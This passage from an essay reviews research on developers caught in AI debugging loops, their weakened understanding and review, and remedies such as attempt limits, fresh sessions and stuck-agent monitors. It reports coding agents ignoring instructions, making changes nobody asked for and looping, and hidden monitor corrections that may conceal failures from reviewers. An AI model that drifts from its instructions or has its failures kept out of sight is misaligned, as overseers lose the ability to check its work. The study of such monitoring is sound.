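Review depends on understanding, and the experimental evidence about understanding is better. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a small web game. One was an agent that edited their code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

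Students with the agent finished more of the game correctly but understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large difference. They could accept or reject each edit and read a summary of what the agent had done, but this did not make up for writing less of the code. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted in the task description tended to understand less than other agent users. Students were not randomly assigned to these shortcuts, so those who took them may have been less interested from the start.

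The questions also differ from a code review because students had to remember which functions their program contained and could see only selected pieces of the code, while a reviewer can see and reread the whole change. Balepur and colleagues therefore show that working code can hide poor understanding, but they don't show how many faults the students would have missed in a review.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 20 students used both GitHub Copilot and an agent called OpenHands. On average, they completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Yet 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. With so few students, that preference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It could also reflect familiarity, because the students were used to Copilot but new to agents.

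One participant said "the bad code and errors" from Copilot helped them understand the changes. This supports the idea that failed fixes can improve later review, but the benefit depends on who works out what went wrong. With Copilot, students ran the code and dealt with the errors themselves, while with OpenHands they more often asked the agent to run, explain and repair the code.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which some participants could use an AI assistant, and a small group of them relied on it for debugging. According to Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library they had not used before, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand, and the gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining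 errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their code, without trying to clarify their own understanding. They averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest score of any group, and took 31 minutes, the longest time. Seven others asked the assistant only about concepts and solved their errors themselves. They averaged 65% and took 22 minutes.

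This is weak evidence that debugging loops damage understanding. The group contained only four people, so one person scoring 40 points higher would have raised its average by 10 points. Nobody assigned them to work this way, and people who were already struggling may have been the most likely to keep asking for help. The assistant could also produce the correct code whenever they asked for it, so their many requests were not necessarily a run of failed fixes. Shen and Tamkin make no causal claim about these patterns.

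The quiz covered a new library, but an experienced developer fixing a checkout page may already know the tools and only need to understand the change. The randomised comparison does suggest one way repeated AI help could weaken review in the long run. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these themselves probably improved their debugging. Someone who always passes errors back to the assistant gets less of that practice.

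*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* gives a similar impression of real debugging loops. After several failed attempts, the participants usually still didn't understand the cause of the bug, so seeing fixes fail had evidently taught them little. But the loops typically occurred on the hardest bugs, and the recordings don't show how much the same people would have understood after an hour without AI.

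### Confidence and silent faults

Poor understanding does more harm when developers don't recognise it, and early evidence suggests they may not. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of Perry and colleagues (2023), participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistants of that time were far weaker than current agents, so the study is a poor guide to how much insecure code people accept today, but the mismatch between confidence and quality has appeared again in newer research.

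*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how failure affects review. In the experiment, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Each person encountered three kinds of agent code: correct code, code with a fault that the automatic checks missed, and code with a fault that made the checks fail. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, actions and physical signs of effort.

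Participants readily recognised faulty code when checks failed, but they often missed silent faults, often while highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem. Others found evidence of the fault but misread it, so a person can run the right test and still approve bad code.

The end of a debugging loop can involve both visible and silent faults. After five visible failures, the developer has good reason to look closely, but the sixth fix passes the obvious check and may contain a silent fault. Catching it depends on whether the extra attention lasts after the symptom has gone. The experiment compared visible faults with silent ones, but it did not vary how many visible failures came before a silent one.

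Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other AI users, whose answers support both views. One said that discovering an invented source had "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things. Another did not look at much of what a coding agent was doing "unless it is not working", which suggests that their attention may end when the failure does. A third said that even a long conversation can be mindless if the replies are mostly like "this did not work, fix this". The researchers say it is unclear whether renewed attention outlasts the failure that caused it.

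The session records in *SWE-chat* could help show whether revision gets worse, because they contain both the conversations and the code the agent wrote at each step. Researchers could count the failed fixes before each commit, find the useless lines those fixes left behind, and measure what share of them the developer removed. For example, a developer who removes 30 of 40 such lines after two failed fixes has removed 75%, while one who removes 40 of 100 after five has removed only 40%. If the share fell as failed fixes increased, that would suggest weaker revision. The share would also depend less on the difficulty of the bug than a count of faults does. Somebody would still have to judge which lines were useless, and the measure would miss developers who threw everything away.

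## Ways to stop sooner and to keep review independent

Persisting too long and reviewing code poorly need separate remedies, because either can happen without the other. The table lists six remedies drawn from research on escalation and on coding agents. Hardly any of the evidence comes from developers in debugging loops.

| Practice | Effect on over-persistence | Effect on review | Tests with coding assistants |
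|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Ends long loops | None directly | Limits on agents' steps, not on developers' requests |
| Written hypothesis before a retry | May expose guessing | Little | None known |
| Return to the last working version | Keeps the manual repair short | Leaves less code to check | Only as part of a restart |
| Fresh session | May remove a wrong diagnosis | None directly | Benchmarks without a developer |
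| Automatic redirection of the agent | May shorten or lengthen the loop | May hide failures | A live trial at Meta |
| Different reviewer | None | Brings in someone from outside the loop | Only with an AI as the reviewer |

### Limits on attempts

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of getting people to respond to bad results instead of putting more money into a losing project. The three that worked best were having people set a minimum target beforehand and agree to change course if they missed it, making a bad outcome less threatening, and telling people that others would judge how they reached the decision. According to the summary in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, people invested more when they expected others to judge the outcome, and listing the pros and cons of each option didn't help.

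The results on accountability are doubtful. Other researchers repeated the original test as closely as they could and found no effect. They again found none when they used a stronger version of the test and a larger sample.

When debugging, a developer could set a minimum target by deciding, before the first request, to read the code after three failed fixes. Who sets the limit may matter. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, executives who wrote their own stopping rule at a product's launch stayed almost as committed to the product as before. A ready-made rule worked better, although it didn't fully remove the bias. This is hard to reconcile with Simonson and Staw, whose participants chose their own targets, but it is a reason to prefer a limit agreed by the whole team.

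Limits can also make people stop too early. The psychologist Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set a mental budget for an activity and stop when they have used it up, even if the next investment would be worthwhile. He argued that people escalate when they have no budget or can't easily track what they are spending. Counting attempts would make a debugging loop easier to track, but a developer might then refuse a promising fourth attempt because the budget was three.

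In the web-shop session, with a limit of three, the developer would have turned to the checkout code after 15 minutes. Reading it would have taken two hours, so the repair would have taken 2 hours 15 minutes instead of 30 minutes. The limit should therefore depend on how long the alternative takes, as in the stopping rule.

An extension makes a limit less rigid. *EET* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that sets the first limit at the number of steps that a quarter of earlier runs stayed within. An agent that reaches this limit gets one extension, up to the median number of steps. A developer could similarly allow two more attempts if the last failure ruled out a cause.

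*EET* uses experience from earlier tasks to end agents' runs early. With GPT-5-mini, early termination lowered one simple agent's cost by 19.4%, and the agent solved 56.6% of tasks, compared with 55.6% without it. Many of the skipped steps were evidently useless. But a program decided when to stop, so the result doesn't show that a developer would keep to a limit.

### A hypothesis before each retry

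Before a fourth attempt, the developer in the web shop could write one line: "The server drops the code when the address changes, so the server log should show a request without it." If the log shows the code arriving, the developer has evidence against that explanation before asking for another fix. A developer who can't write such a line is probably just hoping the next fix will work.

The closest evidence is the experiment by Pala and colleagues. Business students backed a supermarket's discounting strategy, read that it was doing badly and decided how much of €1 million to invest in it. Students with no aid invested an average of €624,000. Those given a list of factors affecting the business invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors influenced each other invested €433,000. The diagram group invested significantly less than the group with no aid, but the difference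 between the diagram and list groups could be due to chance.

These students were given a finished analysis, whereas a developer would have to write the hypothesis. Writing it could backfire, because early confidence can distort how people judge later evidence. The developer should also write down what result would prove the hypothesis wrong. Even if this adds a minute to each 4-minute attempt in the earlier invented example, the third attempt is still worth making.

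### Going back and starting afresh

*Sunk Cost*, a page in a collection of AI coding anti-patterns, recommends changing strategy by the third or fourth iteration, discarding the attempt and starting a new conversation. It reports no test of this advice. Discarding the attempt and starting a new conversation are separate steps, since a developer can restore the last working version but stay in the same chat, or open a new chat but leave the failed fixes in the code.

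Restoring the working version after each failed fix could help with both over-persistence and review. It keeps failed fixes from lengthening the manual repair, and it gives the reviewer one change to read instead of the remains of six. If the developer in the web shop had undone each failed fix, the final change might have been 30 lines instead of 140, and the line that keeps the old discount would have been easier to notice. A failed fix may have been half right, for example because the bug had two causes. Saving each attempt on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, makes it easy to recover.

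A fresh session may remove a wrong diagnosis, and restarts helped language models in Adnan and Kuhn's tests. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs on 466 tasks to simulate a stricter kind of restart. A small model works until a time limit, and then a larger model starts again from the original code, without the small model's edits or reasoning. The two-model system used 16.4% less computing time than the large model alone and solved as many tasks.

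Choosing the model by each task's known difficulty would have saved only slightly more computing, 17.9%, so the time a model has already taken is a useful sign that it won't succeed. However, developers wait longer for tasks that both models attempt, so Zhou and colleagues recommend the method for work that people delegate and check later. They changed the model at each restart, so we can't tell from their results how much the fresh start contributed.

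A new session also loses useful context, such as which causes the developer has already ruled out. A short note can carry this over, but it should contain observations rather than the assistant's explanations. For example, it can safely include "The discount survives a reload but not an address change", but not "The browser is losing the discount", which would carry the wrong diagnosis into the new chat.

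### Detecting a stuck agent

The simplest detectors look for exact repetition. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes one that checks the record of a run for a command that fails twice in the same way, then alerts the model and instructs it to do something else. The check follows fixed rules, so it needs no extra call to a language model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that compares each action with the previous 20 and catches a loop within three repetitions. It then prompts the user to allow the action or break the loop.

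An agent with a wrong diagnosis may never repeat itself exactly. The one in the web shop, for example, kept finding new ways to store the discount code. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based monitor on 300 tasks. The agent failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those failures the monitor never intervened. In those 35 runs the agent had chosen the wrong code to repair, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem.

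A language model can read the agent's reasoning and may catch such mistakes, but someone has to choose how often it checks. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check an agent running on the smaller GPT-5-mini. Of 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, it solved 37 with a check every three steps but only 22 with a check every 15. Some of these successes may reflect the stronger model's advice, or luck on a second run. Of the 145 tasks the agent had solved alone, it failed up to 17 with monitoring, so guidance may also disrupt work that was going well.

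Their own system, Cadence, checks on the agent less often while it is making progress and more often after a serious error. It either adds advice for later steps or discards the agent's next action and makes it choose another. With Cadence, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did unmonitored, and another solved 47 more.

Most of these tools try to get the agent moving again rather than end the search. The prompt in *TokenEconomizer* (2026) calls for a materially different next step and forbids any suggestion that the agent stop or give up. This makes sense if another approach is likely to work, but if the agent can't fix the bug, a new direction only makes the loop longer. The detector that prompts the user to decide what to do at least gives them a chance to stop.

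### Wink at Meta

Wink, a system at Meta, has been tried on real work. In *Wink* (2026), Nanda, Khan and colleagues first studied hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with "Dislike", and sorted the agent's failures into three categories:

- Specification drift, in which the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody asked for.
- Reasoning problems, chiefly loops, in which it repeats similar actions or edits without getting closer to a solution.
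- Tool call failures, in which it keeps using a tool wrongly and doesn't correct the mistake.

They then used a language model to look for these failures in about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use. It found at least one failure in 29.2% of the sessions. Ignored instructions appeared in 15.95% of sessions, tool call failures in 14.02%, unrequested changes in 6.62% and loops in 5.21%. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.59% against 2.18%), although Opus followed instructions better.

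Wink sends the session record to a second model at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If this model finds a failure, Wink adds a correction to the conversation, such as an instruction to reuse a file the agent has already read. The developer doesn't see the correction.

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 sessions in which Wink had intervened. Another language model read up to 15 steps after the intervention and judged whether the agent had stopped the particular misbehaviour and was making progress. It counted 90.93% of sessions with one intervention as recovered, and 79.07% of sessions with several. For reasoning problems, the rates were 94.29% and 73.78%.

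The 90.93% overstates how often a first correction works. When one fails, Wink often intervenes again, which moves the session into the other group. Across both groups, the rate was 84.9%. Some agents would have recovered without help, and the researchers saw cases in which the correction arrived after the agent had already recovered. In a check of some tens of sessions, about one in seven of those the judge had marked as recovered had not recovered. Nobody checked whether the final code was correct, so a recovered agent may still have written a faulty fix.

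A 15-day trial, which split live traffic equally between sessions with and without Wink, gives better evidence. Wink reduced the share of tool calls that failed from 5.29% to 5.07%. It also cut the text that models processed per session by 5.3% and the number of times engineers stepped in by 4.2%. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that could be due to chance. These benefits are real but small, and less striking than the recovery rates. The results give no sign that Wink lengthens the average session, though the average could hide a few much longer loops.

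The fall in engineers' interventions is good if the agent needed less correction. But an engineer who never sees that the agent got stuck in a loop has less reason to check its work carefully. Wink's corrections sometimes made the agent stop and ask the user for input, which Nanda and colleagues consider undesirable because it adds turns. In a debugging loop, such a pause could help the developer. Wink could also list its corrections beside the final change, so that a reviewer would know where the agent had gone wrong.

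### Another person to decide, and another to review

For *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed 42 information systems auditors about projects that had gone wrong. No single factor always worked, but in most cases outsiders (senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants) triggered the turnaround, either by managing existing resources better or by changing the amount the project received.

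*Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (Mähring, Keil and colleagues, 2008) lists seven changes that marked these turnarounds. They include publicly stated limits, clearer criteria for success, more regular evaluation and having different people approve and evaluate a project. Another was more attention to outcomes. This need not conflict with the finding that accountability for outcomes increases commitment, because a team can judge a project by its results without blaming the person who started it. In debugging, the team would ask whether the third fix worked rather than why the developer trusted the assistant.

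A new person may also find it easier to stop. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, bringing in a new decision maker was slightly more effective than a ready-made rule. Dunegan studied a real organisation and found support for dividing responsibility under some conditions, and FORRT lists the results of a 2022 replication on changing responsibility as mixed. The new person needs some distance from the original decision. In experiments summarised by strategy+business, people who shared a birthday with the first decision maker, or sympathised with them, tended to continue the bad decision. A close teammate who helped choose the assistant may therefore be a poor judge of when to give up on it.

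Letting a colleague decide whether to continue doesn't keep review independent. If the colleague takes over the chat and makes the next three attempts, they are no longer independent either, and somebody else should check the result. The reviewer also has to be willing to object, and the developer has to listen. Many of the auditors in Keil (1998), *Blowing the Whistle*, did not want to report a failing project, and one called doing so "career suicide". Managers often ignored the auditors who did report one. A junior developer asked to approve a senior colleague's sixth fix may be in a similar position.

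An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but it misses many errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items, which included code, documents and presentation scripts. The score combined how many errors the model found with how many of its reports were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%. The fresh session had no clear advantage over a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%. All these scores are low, and AI review can supplement a human reviewer but not replace one.

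Human reviewers are often short of time, so a team could require review by a second person only for changes that took more than three attempts. This would apply to few sessions, since most are short. The reviewer should first read the change without the chat, so that the assistant's explanations don't shape their judgement. They should then see a list of the failed fixes and the files they touched. In the web shop, the reviewer would see from that list that one failed fix had changed the server's discount rules, and could test an order shipped abroad.
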